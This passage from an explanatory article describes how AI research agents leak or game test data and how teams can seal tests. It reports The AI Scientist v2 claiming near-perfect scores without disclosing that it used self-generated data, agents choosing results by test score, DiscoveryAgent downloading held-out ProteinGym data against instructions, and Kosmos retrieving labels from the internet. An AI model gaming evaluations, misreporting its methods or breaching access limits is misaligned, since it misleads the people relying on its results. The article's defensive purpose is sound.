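| Choosing results by test score | Yes | Yes |

To detect training on test data, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had not trained on the test data could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test data, unlike some agents in PostTrainBench. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.5% in another. In these runs it used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. A system that generates its own test data has the same problem as an assistant that writes its own unit tests.

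The experiment on choosing results used sets of five candidate studies, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores. The researchers reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept making the same choices.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
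|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems give the test results to the component that picks the winner, so a better language model would not necessarily solve the problem. Developers could solve it by withholding those results from that component. The experiment shows how strongly test scores affect the choice, but not how much choosing this way inflates the reported score. On a test of 10,000 cases, the size used here, the best of five equally good systems would gain at most about half a point by luck.

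Luo and colleagues then had a language model check a set of projects for the four faults, half of which contained them. Its accuracy was 51% with only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Its detection rate for one of the faults, choosing results by test score, rose from 32% to 67%.

Even with the logs, the automatic auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's alarms would be correct. Logs are worth keeping, but a person still has to check what an automatic auditor flags.

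### Keeping the test away from the agent

Researchers can easily withhold the test if they control all the data. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 build medical imaging models from doctors' plain-language requests. The agent received only training and validation data. In each of up to 30 rounds, it made one change, trained the model and kept the change only if the validation score improved. The researchers ran the test after the last round, so the repeated attempts could inflate the validation score but not the test score.

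A sealed test can still mislead if it shares a flaw with the training data. One of the tasks was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Treated patients often have a chest drain, and a model can learn to look for the drain. It will then do well on any test with similar patients but miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The researchers used clinicians' knowledge of this problem to guide the agent, and the partial correlation that measured the model's reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The model's performance on images without drains improved at every hospital or dataset they tried.

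Keeping test data hidden from an agent is harder when the test is public. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) evaluated the research system in *DiscoveryAgent* by dividing the data into a research split, which the agent could use freely, and an evaluation split, which they kept out of its workspace. Afterwards, they took the model the agent had reported as its best and scored it on the evaluation split.

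In an early run on ProteinGym, a public benchmark on the effects of mutations in proteins, DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out data from the internet despite instructions not to. A second agent audited the records and traced the download to a particular round. The researchers restored the system to its state at the end of round 5, blocked known sources of ProteinGym results, restricted its access to files and resumed the work. Later audits found no further access to the held-out data. The researchers also excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the ProteinGym comparison because it had retrieved labels and scores from the internet.

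An agent restored to its state at round 5 has no memory of what it downloaded later. Lee did not have this remedy, because a person who has read the test can't forget it. The remedy is limited, though, because the underlying language model may have been trained on ProteinGym.

The detailed records made the download easier to trace. In a separate experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, falsified half of them and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 was 0.97 with the full records and 0.27 with only the report. This task was easier than the one Luo and colleagues set, because a false number contradicts the record directly, while a bad choice of method may leave no contradiction. The auditing model was also much newer.

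ASIA, the agent that modelled a small drone, had the weakest separation of the three, because Piga and Forgione logged its test scores and relied on an instruction to keep it from using them. Any effect was probably small, because within three attempts the agent had matched the best validation result that a random search found in 30 attempts, and it can't have learned much from three test scores.

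### A working procedure

A team whose assistant builds and tunes a system can protect its final score as follows.

1. Someone outside the project holds the test. This person keeps the cases on a machine that neither the developers nor the assistant can reach, and runs the finished system there. A developer who works alone could ask a colleague to collect new cases once the system is finished.
2. People label the cases from the written requirements, without seeing the system's answers. If they can label only a sample, they can use it to correct a model's labels for the rest, as long as the sample also stays out of tuning.
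3. The assistant may read the requirements, the training and tuning cases, and the scores on the tuning cases. It may not read the test cases, their labels or any score on them. File permissions and network blocks should enforce this, because an instruction may not. If the test has ever been public, new cases are safer than a list of blocked sites.
4. The assistant may score versions on the tuning set as often as it likes. The holder runs the test once, after the team has committed to a version. If the team changes the system because of the result, the old test becomes part of the tuning set and the next score needs new cases.
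5. The team publishes the score together with the number of versions it tried and the number of times anyone ran the test. It also states who wrote and labelled the cases, which models helped, what the assistant could read, and whether anything leaked. It keeps the logs and the code so that others can check these statements.

The fourth rule can be frustrating. Lee's test showed that a confidence threshold chosen in validation made QueryProof decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Lee left the threshold alone because checking a new one would have required a second run on the same test. The published system is probably not the best one available, but its score did not benefit from a second try.

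A small project may not be able to spare many labelled cases for tuning. The refund team has 200 tickets labelled by staff. If it uses half of them for tuning, the margin of error on the final score of a classifier that scores 80% grows from about 5.5 points to about 8. The team could instead tune on machine-labelled tickets and keep all 200 for the test. The labeller's mistakes would then influence the system, but any harm they did would show in the final score.

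For unit tests, the team can apply the same rules on a smaller scale. Before the assistant writes any code, someone who knows the returns policy writes down the expected result for a few cases where a misreading would change the answer, such as an item that arrived nine days after the order. The assistant can write the remaining tests in a separate session that contains the requirement but not the code. Those tests may still repeat a misreading, which the person's cases can catch. When a test and the code disagree, a person should check the requirement before changing either, because an assistant told only to make the tests pass may change the one that was right.

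Whoever holds the test can also look for leaks without showing it to anyone. They can run Lee's check, which lists every phrase or special rule in the program that matches test cases but no tuning cases. They can also adapt the reversed labels that Luo and colleagues used, by giving the assistant a validation set in which a random 20% of the yes/no labels are wrong and keeping a record of which ones. If the assistant reports a score well above 80%, it has either fitted the system to those labels or scored it on something else.
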